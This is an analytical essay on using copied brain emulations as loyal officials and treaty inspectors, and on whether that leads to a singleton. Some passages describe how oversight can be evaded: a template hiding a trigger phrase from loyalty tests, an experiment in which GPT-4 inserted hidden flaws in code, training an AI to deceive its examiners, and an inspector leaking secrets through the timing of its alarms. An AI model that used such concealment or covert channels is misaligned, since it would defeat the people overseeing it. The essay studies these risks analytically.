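# Enforcing Global Agreements with Brain Emulations, and Whether This Leads to a Singleton

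## Brain emulation, copying and the idea of a singleton

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular human brain in software, closely enough that the software would behave as that person would. Nobody has achieved it for any animal, and researchers who have estimated a date for human emulation mostly put it decades away. Philosophers and economists are still interested in it because an emulated person could be copied like any other file. A government could then fill its ministries, police and army with copies of a few people it trusts.

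Carl Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copied emulations with known loyalties could enforce treaties between states that distrust each other, and could also keep a tyranny in power forever. Writers who accept his premises still disagree about whether the world would end up under a single authority and who would run it.

### From a brain to a program

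*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the field. In the process it describes, researchers first record the activity of neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals, in a living brain. They use electrodes or fluorescent markers, and sometimes switch chosen neurons on or off to see the effect. After death, they fix the brain tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from slice to slice while people correct the errors. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses, the points of contact between them. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, tune them against the recordings, and connect the model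 to a virtual or robotic body so that it can sense and act. Mapping destroys the brain, so an emulation made this way would replace the original person and could not work alongside them.

Patrick Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the wiring diagram gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not the strength or delay of each contact, nor the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them.

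Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 framework. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters a lot for the political argument, because a state that hands power to a copy of a trusted official needs the copy to act as the official would in unforeseen situations.

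### What a person in software could do

Anna Salamon observed in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, that the first digital mind is hard to make, but that further ones can be copied across the available hardware as quickly as other software. A template is the scanned and prepared mind from which copies are made, and a copy clan is all the emulations made from one template.

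An operator can also save an emulation's state and start identical copies from it at any time. Because human output varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom, Shulman suggests that an employer could save a worker's state regularly, find the moment of peak performance, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies.

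A reset ends the running copy and restarts from the saved state, erasing everything the copy learned since the snapshot, including any secrets. It also undoes value drift, the change in a copy's aims or loyalties caused by its experiences after copying. Salamon joked that Big Brother could use resets to keep a person's goals fixed.

An emulation's speed can also be adjusted, if the hardware allows it. Salamon considered a country with a four-year lead over its nearest rival, the lead she says the United States had with the atomic bomb. If that country had emulations running a thousand times faster than a human brain, those four years would give it four thousand years of thinking time. This assumes that fast computers are abundant, but the earliest emulations might be slow and very expensive.

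Finally, an emulation senses only what its host feeds it and can reach the outside world only through channels its host provides. Operators can therefore run it in a sealed environment, stage situations to see how it reacts, and limit what it sends out. Shulman relies on staged situations to test loyalty, and on restricted channels to keep inspectors from carrying a country's secrets home.

### Where the research stands

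The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. An international group published this connectome, which covers the 166,700 neurons of the fly's brain and nerve cord, in September 2026. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), put the reconstruction at the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the map at Google Research, count 125 million synaptic connections in it in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach".

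Running a mapped brain is a separate problem from mapping it, and the fly is again the best case. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier map, of a female fly's brain, into a working model. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, accumulating input, leaking some of it away, and firing when it reached a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity passed through the network to the motor neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis, as real flies do when they taste something sweet. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, notes that only the layout and the number of contacts came from measurement, and that tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

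In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems presented a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, with a model of more than 125,000 neurons driving a simulated body. But The Decoder reported, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, that the published code was based on the 2024 model, and that the company had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. After the male map appeared, enthusiasts posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one had trained it on a single piece of music, and it failed on others.

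Mammals are much further off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. In a human sample of about the same size, people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. To learn how structure produces activity, modellers need recordings and wiring diagrams from the same individual. Such paired data are very rare, though Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary set for a larval zebrafish.

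Learning is the gap that matters most to the political argument. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from a language model, explains that most current models keep the strength of every synapse fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory. The rules for how synapses change over hours and days depend on molecular processes that researchers cannot yet observe in an intact brain. If modellers got these rules slightly wrong, the memo suggests, the emulation would resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with altered emotions, learning and personality. Frequent resets would limit the build-up of such errors but not remove them, and a government that had chosen a template for its loyalty would have to check that the emulation was still loyal.

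The cost of mapping brains is falling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), Schons cites a 2023 estimate that a full mouse map would take up to 17 years and need billions of dollars for human checking alone. He now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, and he expects the first human brain on a computer within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades, but one of the institute's scientists worked on the same survey as Schons, so the two forecasts are hardly independent.

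### The assumption about timing

Shulman's argument assumes that emulations arrive before AI systems that surpass them. If AI systems could already outperform people at nearly everything, a state would have little reason to build its power on copies of people, and the outcome of competition between states would depend on who controlled the AI systems.

Many doubt that brain emulation will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most of what human minds do. The memo's author expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and writes that practically everyone who has considered the matter thinks it will precede human emulation. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, and says the pace of AI has left him less sure. Salamon said she was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation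 needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI.

Emulations might still follow soon after AGI. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI system could produce them, and the memo estimates that getting from AGI to a human emulation would take about six months at the fastest, and realistically a year or more. Even so, Shulman's 2010 assumption that emulations would come first now looks unlikely, and his argument is best read as describing what would follow if they did.

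### What a singleton is

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

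A singleton can be good or bad, and either a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet the definition. A singleton also need not be a government in the usual sense. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers favour others who follow it. If enough people adopt the code, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, holdouts may find it in their own interest to join, until the code is universal. If the code then guided behaviour closely enough to produce coordinated action across the whole world, it would be a singleton.

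Conversely, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach, since it would not be the highest agency in its world. A singleton may also contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton, but he called the question open.

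A singleton could form when one party gains what Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014, chapter 5) calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The 2005 note already describes an agency that gains a decisive lead and uses it to stop others from catching up. A party with this advantage would not necessarily form a singleton, since it might decline to use the advantage. A singleton might also form by consent, without any party ever being far ahead.

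### Shulman's claim

Shulman presented the idea at a seminar in Oxford in January 2010, under the title *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in the paper of the same year. He describes what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In practice this mostly means being willing to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy.

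Rulers normally depend on officials who have their own ambitions and whose opinions change. A superorganism could instead staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of the same saved states, replacing each copy after a short period of work, before its views could shift. Shulman imagines up to one such copy for every other resident. These copies could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but they could also sustain permanent totalitarianism. Because rival superorganisms could form joint inspection teams, he thinks the method could extend across borders and eventually bind many superorganisms into a global singleton.

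He concludes that emulations make a singleton easier to form, which raises the danger of a singleton with objectionable values but lowers the danger of unrestrained competition. Under such competition, employers would keep making copies until wages barely covered the rent of the hardware. Any lineage that raised its output by altering its own mind could then outbid the rest, even if the change risked insanity or altered values, and the others would have to make similar changes or be outcompeted. Over time the population might lose most of what people now care about. A singleton could forbid this competition.

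Shulman does not estimate the size of either effect, so we cannot tell from the paper whether emulation makes the future safer on balance. He describes the seven-page paper as a very brief sketch. He also claims only that emulations would make a singleton easier to form, so a reader can accept this and still believe that none will form.

There are four positions on this question. The first is that several emulation powers, meaning states or other bodies that can make and run emulations on a large scale, will bind themselves by treaties that their copied inspectors enforce, and each will survive as a power. The second is that they will go further and place themselves under one shared authority. The third, which contradicts both, is that whoever first has the technology will use its lead to disarm the rest and rule alone. The fourth is that no singleton will form, because no one will manage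 to subdue or unite the competing powers.

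## How copied officials could be selected, tested and kept loyal

Treaty inspectors, a shared world authority and a conqueror's police would all need copies that their makers could trust to stay loyal. Shulman's few scattered sentences on how to produce them omit most of the practical detail.

### The method step by step

A government would first choose a person to copy. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity, suitable values and a view of personal identity that makes deletion tolerable to them. There would be few candidates, because scanning destroys the brain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an interview with Anders Sandberg about his 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation, compares the process to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Sandberg adds that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom researchers would have a duty to look after.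 For these reasons, a state could not simply scan a thousand people, keep the best one and discard the rest.

Examiners would then start copies of the template and put them in staged situations. One copy might receive a bribe, another a forged order, another the news that rebels have taken the capital. Each copy would start from the same moment with no memory of the other tests, so examiners could run thousands of tests without the copies growing suspicious, as a human recruit would. They could also change one detail at a time to see what makes a difference. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. She said that testing and retesting a person from the same start, and then fitting them into a carefully designed role, would come closer to that kind of control than anything before it.

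Shulman also wants examiners to observe the emulation's software directly. They could record every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living human brain. But they would have to work out which patterns of activity accompany lying or a concealed plan, and Shulman does not explain how. Copying would make this research easier. Examiners could start two copies from the same saved state, ask one to lie and the other to tell the truth about the same thing, and compare the recordings.

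Once the examiners approve an emulation, they save its state. Many jobs need background knowledge, so Shulman suggests saving a new snapshot after a copy has learned it. Because that copy's mind now differs slightly from the one that passed, a careful government would test it again. Operators then fill every post with copies of the new snapshot, starting a new copy for each short shift.

Short shifts limit value drift because they keep every working copy close to the mind that examiners tested. If a shift lasts eight hours, examiners can run test copies through a full shift and question them at the end, when they have as much experience in the post as any working copy will ever have. Human officials who have served for twenty years have each had different experiences, including some that no examiner foresaw.

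The approved state would still need updating, because laws and technologies change and a copy of someone scanned in 2060 would be badly out of date by 2080. Shulman also expects employers to train thousands or millions of copies in different ways and build the next template from the best performers. The LessWrong wiki's entry on superorganisms, by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, warns that such selection could carry the copies' goals far from those of people today. Nightly resets would not prevent this, because the goals would change between versions of the template. A government could guard against it by keeping the old versions and having copies of them question the new ones.

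The economist Robin Hanson raises another difficulty with updating in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias. When copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The government would then have to choose whose experience to keep, or maintain many templates and test each one. Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain, which is part of his case against a singleton.

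### What a clean test record proves

Suppose examiners run n independent trials and the copies pass them all. If the copies' true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent, because any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for large n gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

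| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures if a million copies each face one such situation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | up to 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but a government with only the test record cannot rule out the figures in the last column, and its copies would face such situations repeatedly. Suppose a million posts are each filled by three eight-hour shifts a day, and one shift in a thousand involves a serious temptation. Then 3,000 copies would face one every day. After 3,000 trials without a betrayal, the bound still allows about three betrayals a day, or 1,100 a year.

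The trials also have to be independent, which is harder with copies than with people. If the software has no random element and examiners start the same saved state in the same scenario 3,000 times, they will see the same behaviour each time and will have run only one trial. Examiners therefore need a new situation for each trial, drawn at random from those the copies will meet at work. Then p is the share of such situations in which this particular mind fails.

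The condition that real situations resemble the tests is harder still to meet. Suppose that 1 per cent of the temptations copies face at work are of a kind that examiners never staged. The bound does not cover these, so in the worst case the copies give in to all of them. The limit on the overall failure rate then rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent, or 11,000 betrayals for every million temptations. More tests of the familiar kind cannot bring this limit below 1 per cent. Wars and coups are likely to be among the untested situations, because they are rare and hard to imitate convincingly, and they are also when disloyalty does the most damage.

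### A template who hides his loyalties

A would-be traitor knows before his brain is scanned that examiners will test his copies, so he can resolve to behave perfectly until he hears a phrase he has arranged with an accomplice. Every copy inherits the plan, and examiners who do not know the phrase could run three billion trials without triggering it.

Examiners have some advantages over a copied official. They can question the same mind thousands of times, with a new interrogator and approach each time, and the copy learns nothing from its earlier mistakes. A slip by one copy exposes every copy of that mind. Recordings of the software might also show a plan that the copy never mentions, if anyone had learned to read them.

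It would be possible to measure how well these checks work. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed a way to test similar checks on AI systems, which was to train an AI to deceive its examiners while appearing to follow the rules and see whether it got through. He cited an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had the language model GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws and tried out ways of keeping the flawed ones out. He said that the researchers made some progress but did not catch everything. For emulations, the equivalent would be to recruit volunteers who agree to hide an allegiance, scan them, and count how many the examiners find. The count would be a rough guide, because volunteers who are only acting may be easier or harder to catch than real traitors.

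Selecting for loyalty can also go wrong when the template is sincere. In the same interview, Shulman imagined a regime that uses AI to maximize its people's scores on a "loyalty index". The highest scorers would be people who could keep believing the party line as the party changed it, and he thought this might drive later leaders partly mad. A government that picked its template by such a score might get someone who believes whatever an apparent superior tells him, which would make him very easy to deceive with a forged order.

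### Short memories and shared weaknesses

A copy on an eight-hour shift knows only what was in its saved state and what it reads or hears during the shift. It cannot remember whether yesterday's orders came from the same minister, or whether the court ruling in its file existed last week. Anyone who can alter the files can get a loyal copy to do something disloyal, for example by inserting a notice that parliament has lawfully removed the president. Loyalty tests would not have caught this, because the copy's loyalty has not changed.

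Resets also help an attacker who works by persuasion. A guard who is reset every night forgets any bribe offered that day, and so isn't on the alert the next day as a human guard would be. The attacker can try a different argument each day until one works, unless someone else keeps a record and warns the new copy.

A government could sign its records cryptographically and store the key for checking signatures in the approved state, so that a forger would need the signing key as well as access to the files. It could also overlap shifts so that each outgoing copy briefs the next in person. But an outgoing copy that has been deceived, or has begun to change its views, passes on its false beliefs or changed views. Letting copies remember more and tell each other more gives their values more opportunity to drift.

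All of this depends on secure computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing power is easy to steal. Hanson adds that emulations would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people. The theft of one saved state would be especially serious for a government of copies, because the thief could run the stolen official in private and try thousands of lies on him until one worked. The same lie would then probably work on every copy in service.

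The main difference between a copied civil service and a human one is that copies can all fail together. If 0.1 per cent of a million human officials are corruptible, the other 999,000 can catch them. If a template has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given kind of crisis, there is a one in a thousand chance that all million copies fail in it together. The expected number of failures is 1,000 in both cases, but in the second there are no officials left to stop them.

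A government could reduce this risk by placing copies of two unrelated templates at every important post, so that a betrayal would require both. If each failed in one case in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would fail in one case in a million. They would probably fail together more often than that, because two people from the same country, trained by the same service and reading the same forged file, are likely to make the same mistake.

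### Loyal to whom?

Examiners also have to decide whether to test for loyalty to a person, to an office or to a text such as a constitution. In quiet times all three usually lead to the same behaviour, so examiners could not tell them apart by testing copies in ordinary situations.

Loyalty to a person, to an office and to a constitution lead to different behaviour in a crisis. Suppose a president loses an election and orders the police, who are copies, to cancel the result. Copies loyal to him obey. Copies loyal to the office have to decide whether he still holds it, and copies loyal to the constitution have to interpret its clause on disputed elections. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that in Latin America the president and congress have often opposed each other, with the supreme court on one side or divided, and the army has ended up choosing. He was discussing automated armed forces, and his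 interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that weapons which all follow the same general would be extremely unstable. Shulman agreed that such forces must be able to refuse illegal orders. He added that they must also resist illegal reprogramming, because otherwise a usurper would change their instructions first.

Loyalty to a person can also fail because an emulation remembers its leader as he was on the day of the snapshot. If he later changes his policies, the emulation may conclude that he has betrayed the cause or that an impostor is giving the orders.

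Loyalty to a text avoids this, but the text must still be interpreted. Human officers who read an unclear clause differently may split, which can start a civil war but can also stop a coup. A clan that starts from one saved state and sees the same evidence will nearly always read the clause the same way, so the interpretation of one person, perhaps long dead, would settle the matter for the whole country. Shulman proposes that several factions audit AI forces together and that a large majority approve the forces' motives in advance. The same approach would suit copied officials, and it would have to include staged constitutional crises in which the person, the office and the text conflict.

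### Why a copy might accept deletion

Copies would not stay loyal for long if they feared being deleted at the end of their shift. Shulman notes that self-concerned emulations would rather escape than let operators replace them. He describes several beliefs, already held by some people, that could lead a copy to accept deletion, and he does not think any one of them is necessary.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, rather than personal identity. Connectedness consists of direct links such as memories and intentions, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. Someone who accepts this may think that leaving behind a copy with the same memories and aims is as good as surviving. The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds a functionally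 identical one elsewhere. According to Shulman, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies.

But the teletransporter case is about a person's continuation, whereas after a reset, the copy that starts work tomorrow comes from the saved state and has no memory of today. It is closer to a sibling of today's copy than to its future self. Shulman mentions this gap and suggests, using a comparison that goes back to Hanson, that losing the day might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of heavy drinking, which few people regard as a death. Someone who thinks that survival depends on the same physical brain continuing will reject the comparison, because the drinker still has his brain and nothing is left of the deleted copy.

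A copy could also believe that deletion is death and accept it for the sake of a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might accept being replaced by a copy that would do more good.

Even a template who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to encourage this attitude before copying. If she cares equally about two future copies, she will probably serve both best by training herself so that they will care equally about each other. Real people might find this difficult. Two copies of one person would probably agree about politics, but each might still want the money, or the next day of life, for itself.

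Another possibility is to get consent before copying. Hanson points out that a copy can in effect agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including when it will end, because it will start with the same mind as the template who agrees. He thinks that finding people who peacefully accept such terms would take far less selection than finding people devoted to a superorganism. A copy might still regret the agreement in its last hour, and if one copy does, many others probably will too. So examiners would need to test a copy's willingness to be deleted at the end of its shift, when it has the most to lose.

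### The objection to ending so many minds

If each copy is deleted after its shift, a million posts with three shifts a day would require about 1.1 billion deletions a year, and one-hour shifts would require almost nine billion. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. If each deletion is a death, a single government department could cause more deaths in a year than all the wars in history. If it is more like amnesia, the loss each year is a million years of experience that nobody will remember.

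Sandberg's view lies between these. He told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, which he calls a partial death and considers less bad. This supports short shifts, since losing an hour of memories is less bad than losing a year of them. But the death is partial only if someone restarts the saved state. If the government retires a template, deleting its last copy is a full death.

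Testing copies raises a moral problem even if they are painlessly deleted afterward. To find out whether an official will give in to torture or to threats against his children, examiners have to make a copy believe that these things are happening. Sandberg holds that an emulation's suffering is as bad as a human's, and that people should assume emulations can suffer even if they doubt it. He leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for painful or lethal experiments, knowing that a backup will replace it. Current ethics of self-experimentation forbid this because some acts are considered unacceptable in science even with consent, though he notes that ideas about acceptable risk have changed before.

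Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that some digital minds might have a claim to moral or political status, and that simply applying current human norms to them would not always be appropriate. If so, it may be a mistake to count a reset as a killing, and it may also be a mistake to assume that the template's consent settles the matter for a copy who cannot leave. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski treats emulated minds as vulnerable beings and looks for ways to protect them.

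A government that took the objection seriously could store each finished copy instead of deleting it, so that it could be run again. The end of a shift would then be more like an indefinite sleep. But the stored copies would keep every secret they had learned, and erasing those secrets is much of the reason to reset treaty inspectors. Salamon thought that moral objections might prevent such uses of emulation altogether, but they would restrain only the governments that shared them, and a rival that did not could go on testing.

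### What would show that copied loyalty holds

No human emulation exists, so there is no direct evidence yet. If emulations arrive, the first useful measurement would be the share of volunteers hiding an allegiance whom examiners miss. Examiners could also put copies of many templates through the same situations and see how often different templates fail in the same ones, which would show how much protection a second clan provides.

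Staged incidents during ordinary shifts would test whether laboratory tests resemble real work. If copies that took no bribes in the laboratory took some at their posts, the difference would show how far off the 3/n bound was. Comparing copies at the start and end of a shift, and one version of the template with the next, would reveal drift.

Evidence from real crises would build up much more slowly, since a government cannot produce wars and disputed successions at will. If copied officials went through thirty such crises without a betrayal, the same formula would still allow a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

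## The case for treaties enforced by resettable inspectors

Inspecting treaty compliance would be a modest job for copied officials. They would govern nobody, and each country would keep its own government and army. For several emulation powers to coexist under binding treaties, they would need something like these inspections, because each would have strong reasons to cheat and would suspect the others of cheating.

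### Why states refuse inspection

Arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling, because rivals who cut their forces together could keep the same balance of power and spend much less. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse open inspections because their rivals would see too much. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation for why states don't sign arms treaties is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival look wherever it likes.

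In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Inspection has to be thorough enough that cheating would probably fail, which sets a minimum level of openness. But if the monitoring state learns too much, it will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and this sets a maximum. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no treaty is possible.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. Shulman's protocol, published nine years earlier, is an attempt to build inspections of this kind.

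Arms control between the world wars offers some support for the model. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not agree to limit armies or air forces, where a treaty would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspection because it would have shown how weak British forces were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

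Similarly, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They had other disagreements too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which instruments could not always tell from earthquakes.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the obstacle is common, but harmless inspections might not have ended those arms races, since states also arm for prestige and domestic political reasons.

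### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM installed cameras at weapons plants and laboratories, and by the end its monitoring system covered more than 300 sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio.

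Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that the American technicians who built these relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to pick up the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Neither the head of UNSCOM nor his successor knew. The intercepted traffic had little to do with banned weapons but was valuable to American military planners.

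Gellman relied on anonymous officials, and Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when it installed the relays, doubted the story. He said that Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. Spokesmen for the American government declined to deny the story. Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if it was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

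Separate press reports, which the Arms Control Association summarised, said that the United States used UNSCOM to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information helped it choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and blocked inspectors mainly at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of the security service that guarded him. The same service had also hidden the weapons programmes, so a thorough inspection had to include it. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. An inspector who could check the palaces and then forget their layout might have prevented the war.

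### Shulman's protocol

Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of its own template. He proposes that they inspect each other using teams that include copies from every party to the treaty.

Shulman's joint team addresses the fear of biased inspectors without requiring anyone to be neutral, because each government has its own tested official at the site. A neutral inspector who reported only on compliance would also remove the conflict between openness and security, as Coe and Vaynman point out, but each state would have to believe that the inspector was honest and that its rival had not infiltrated the inspectorate. After the reports from Iraq, a UN panel moved toward neutral inspectors, recommending that UNSCOM employ UN staff where it could instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced'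 Monitoring Regime*.

The team would run inside an open-source program that protects the copies from tampering. The computer would probably be in the inspected country, whose government might otherwise edit the inspectors or switch them off. Since anyone can read the code, each party can check that no other party has given itself secret control over the team.

A government could still show the inspectors old footage of an empty factory. Shulman therefore has all members jointly inspect the sensor feeds. He does not say whether the members are the governments or their copies inside the program. They would have to be the copies, because a government watching the raw feeds would learn everything the rest of the protocol is meant to keep from it.

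Each copy would also have its own way to alert the outside world. If the team had to agree before raising an alarm, the copy from the cheating state could block it.

The inspectors' messages would all be short and public, to address the inspected country's fear that an inspector will pass its secrets to his own government. A short message leaves little room for a code, and publishing it lets every party see exactly what the inspectors have sent.

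The last step is to reset the team regularly, so that it keeps no memory of what it has seen. Shulman concludes that a country could then let foreign monitors into its territory without fearing that their knowledge would help anyone attack it, except to punish it for breaking the treaty.

In a missile factory, for example, ten copies from five countries might start from their saved states at eight in the morning. They could read the design drawings, stock records and engineers' emails, and compare them with what the cameras showed. At four in the afternoon the program would publish the word "compliant" and end the copies, and ten fresh copies would start the next morning. Governments could already arrange mixed teams, open designs and short public reports with human inspectors, but they cannot make a human inspector forget what they saw, and they could not afford ten in every factory every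 day.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains G from a violation that succeeds and suffers a penalty P if inspectors catch it in time. If the chance of detection is q, the state's expected gain from cheating is (1 − q)G − qP, which is negative only when q is greater than G/(G + P). With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 25, the chance of detection must exceed 80 per cent to make the expected gain negative. A penalty of 100 would lower this threshold to 50 per cent, and a penalty of 400 would lower it to 20 per cent.

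The penalty deters only if someone imposes it. According to an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, the US government is usually reluctant to confront treaty violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If governments act on three in four detected violations, and the cheat keeps its gain in the fourth case, then even perfect detection leaves a 75 per cent chance of punishment, which is too low to deter anyone in the example. Better inspectors cannot solve this, though governments would find it harder to ignore a public report from a team that includes the accused state's own official.

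How long a violation takes also matters. If an inspection has a 15 per cent chance of uncovering a secret project, ten inspections have a chance of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or just over 80 per cent. Copies who inspected daily would reach the threshold in ten days. Human inspectors who came once a month would need ten months, so a cheat who finished in six months would still gain on average.

But this calculation assumes that inspections are independent, and identical copies tend to behave the same way, as they do in loyalty tests. A team that overlooks a false wall on Monday will probably overlook it on Tuesday. The treaty members would need to rotate templates and give each team different instructions. They might also want to keep a sealed log inside the program, because some violations show up only as a slow change, such as a little material going missing each week.

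### How much a report can give away

A message chosen from 2ᵏ possibilities can carry at most k bits of information. A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" therefore carries at most one bit, and daily verdicts carry at most 365 bits a year. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so ten pages of a human inspector's notes, at 3,000 letters a page, hold about 30,000 bits. Daily verdicts from one site would take more than eighty years to carry as much. A human inspector also remembers things that are not in the notes.

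The total grows with the number of sites. Daily verdicts from 300 sites, about as many as UNSCOM's system covered, could carry up to 109,500 bits a year, more than three such notebooks. Honest verdicts would carry far less, because nearly all would be the same and readers learn little from a message they expected.

A dishonest inspector could do more with the same channel. Suppose one copy is secretly working for its government and can risk one false alarm a year without attracting suspicion. It can choose any of 365 days or stay silent, giving it 366 possible signals, or about 8.5 bits. If its government had numbered the inspected country's bunkers beforehand, it could learn from the date of a single alarm which one holds the military command. The copy would remember the plan after each reset if its government had told the template before taking the snapshot. But it would have to find the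 right bunker within one shift, because each reset would erase its clues.

The treaty could further reduce how much information leaks through this channel. The program could publish verdicts at a fixed minute, so that nobody could use the timing as a code. It could also delay every alarm by a random number of days, which would make the date of an alarm less informative but would also delay the warning of a real violation. Some information would still leak, and each government would have to decide how much it could accept.

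### Who built the machine, and who points the cameras

People can't tell what the chips do by reading open-source code. A chip maker could add a circuit that copies the inspectors' memories before each reset, without changing the published program. If Gellman's sources were right, UNSCOM's relays had the same weakness, because they did their known job while their builders secretly used them for another.

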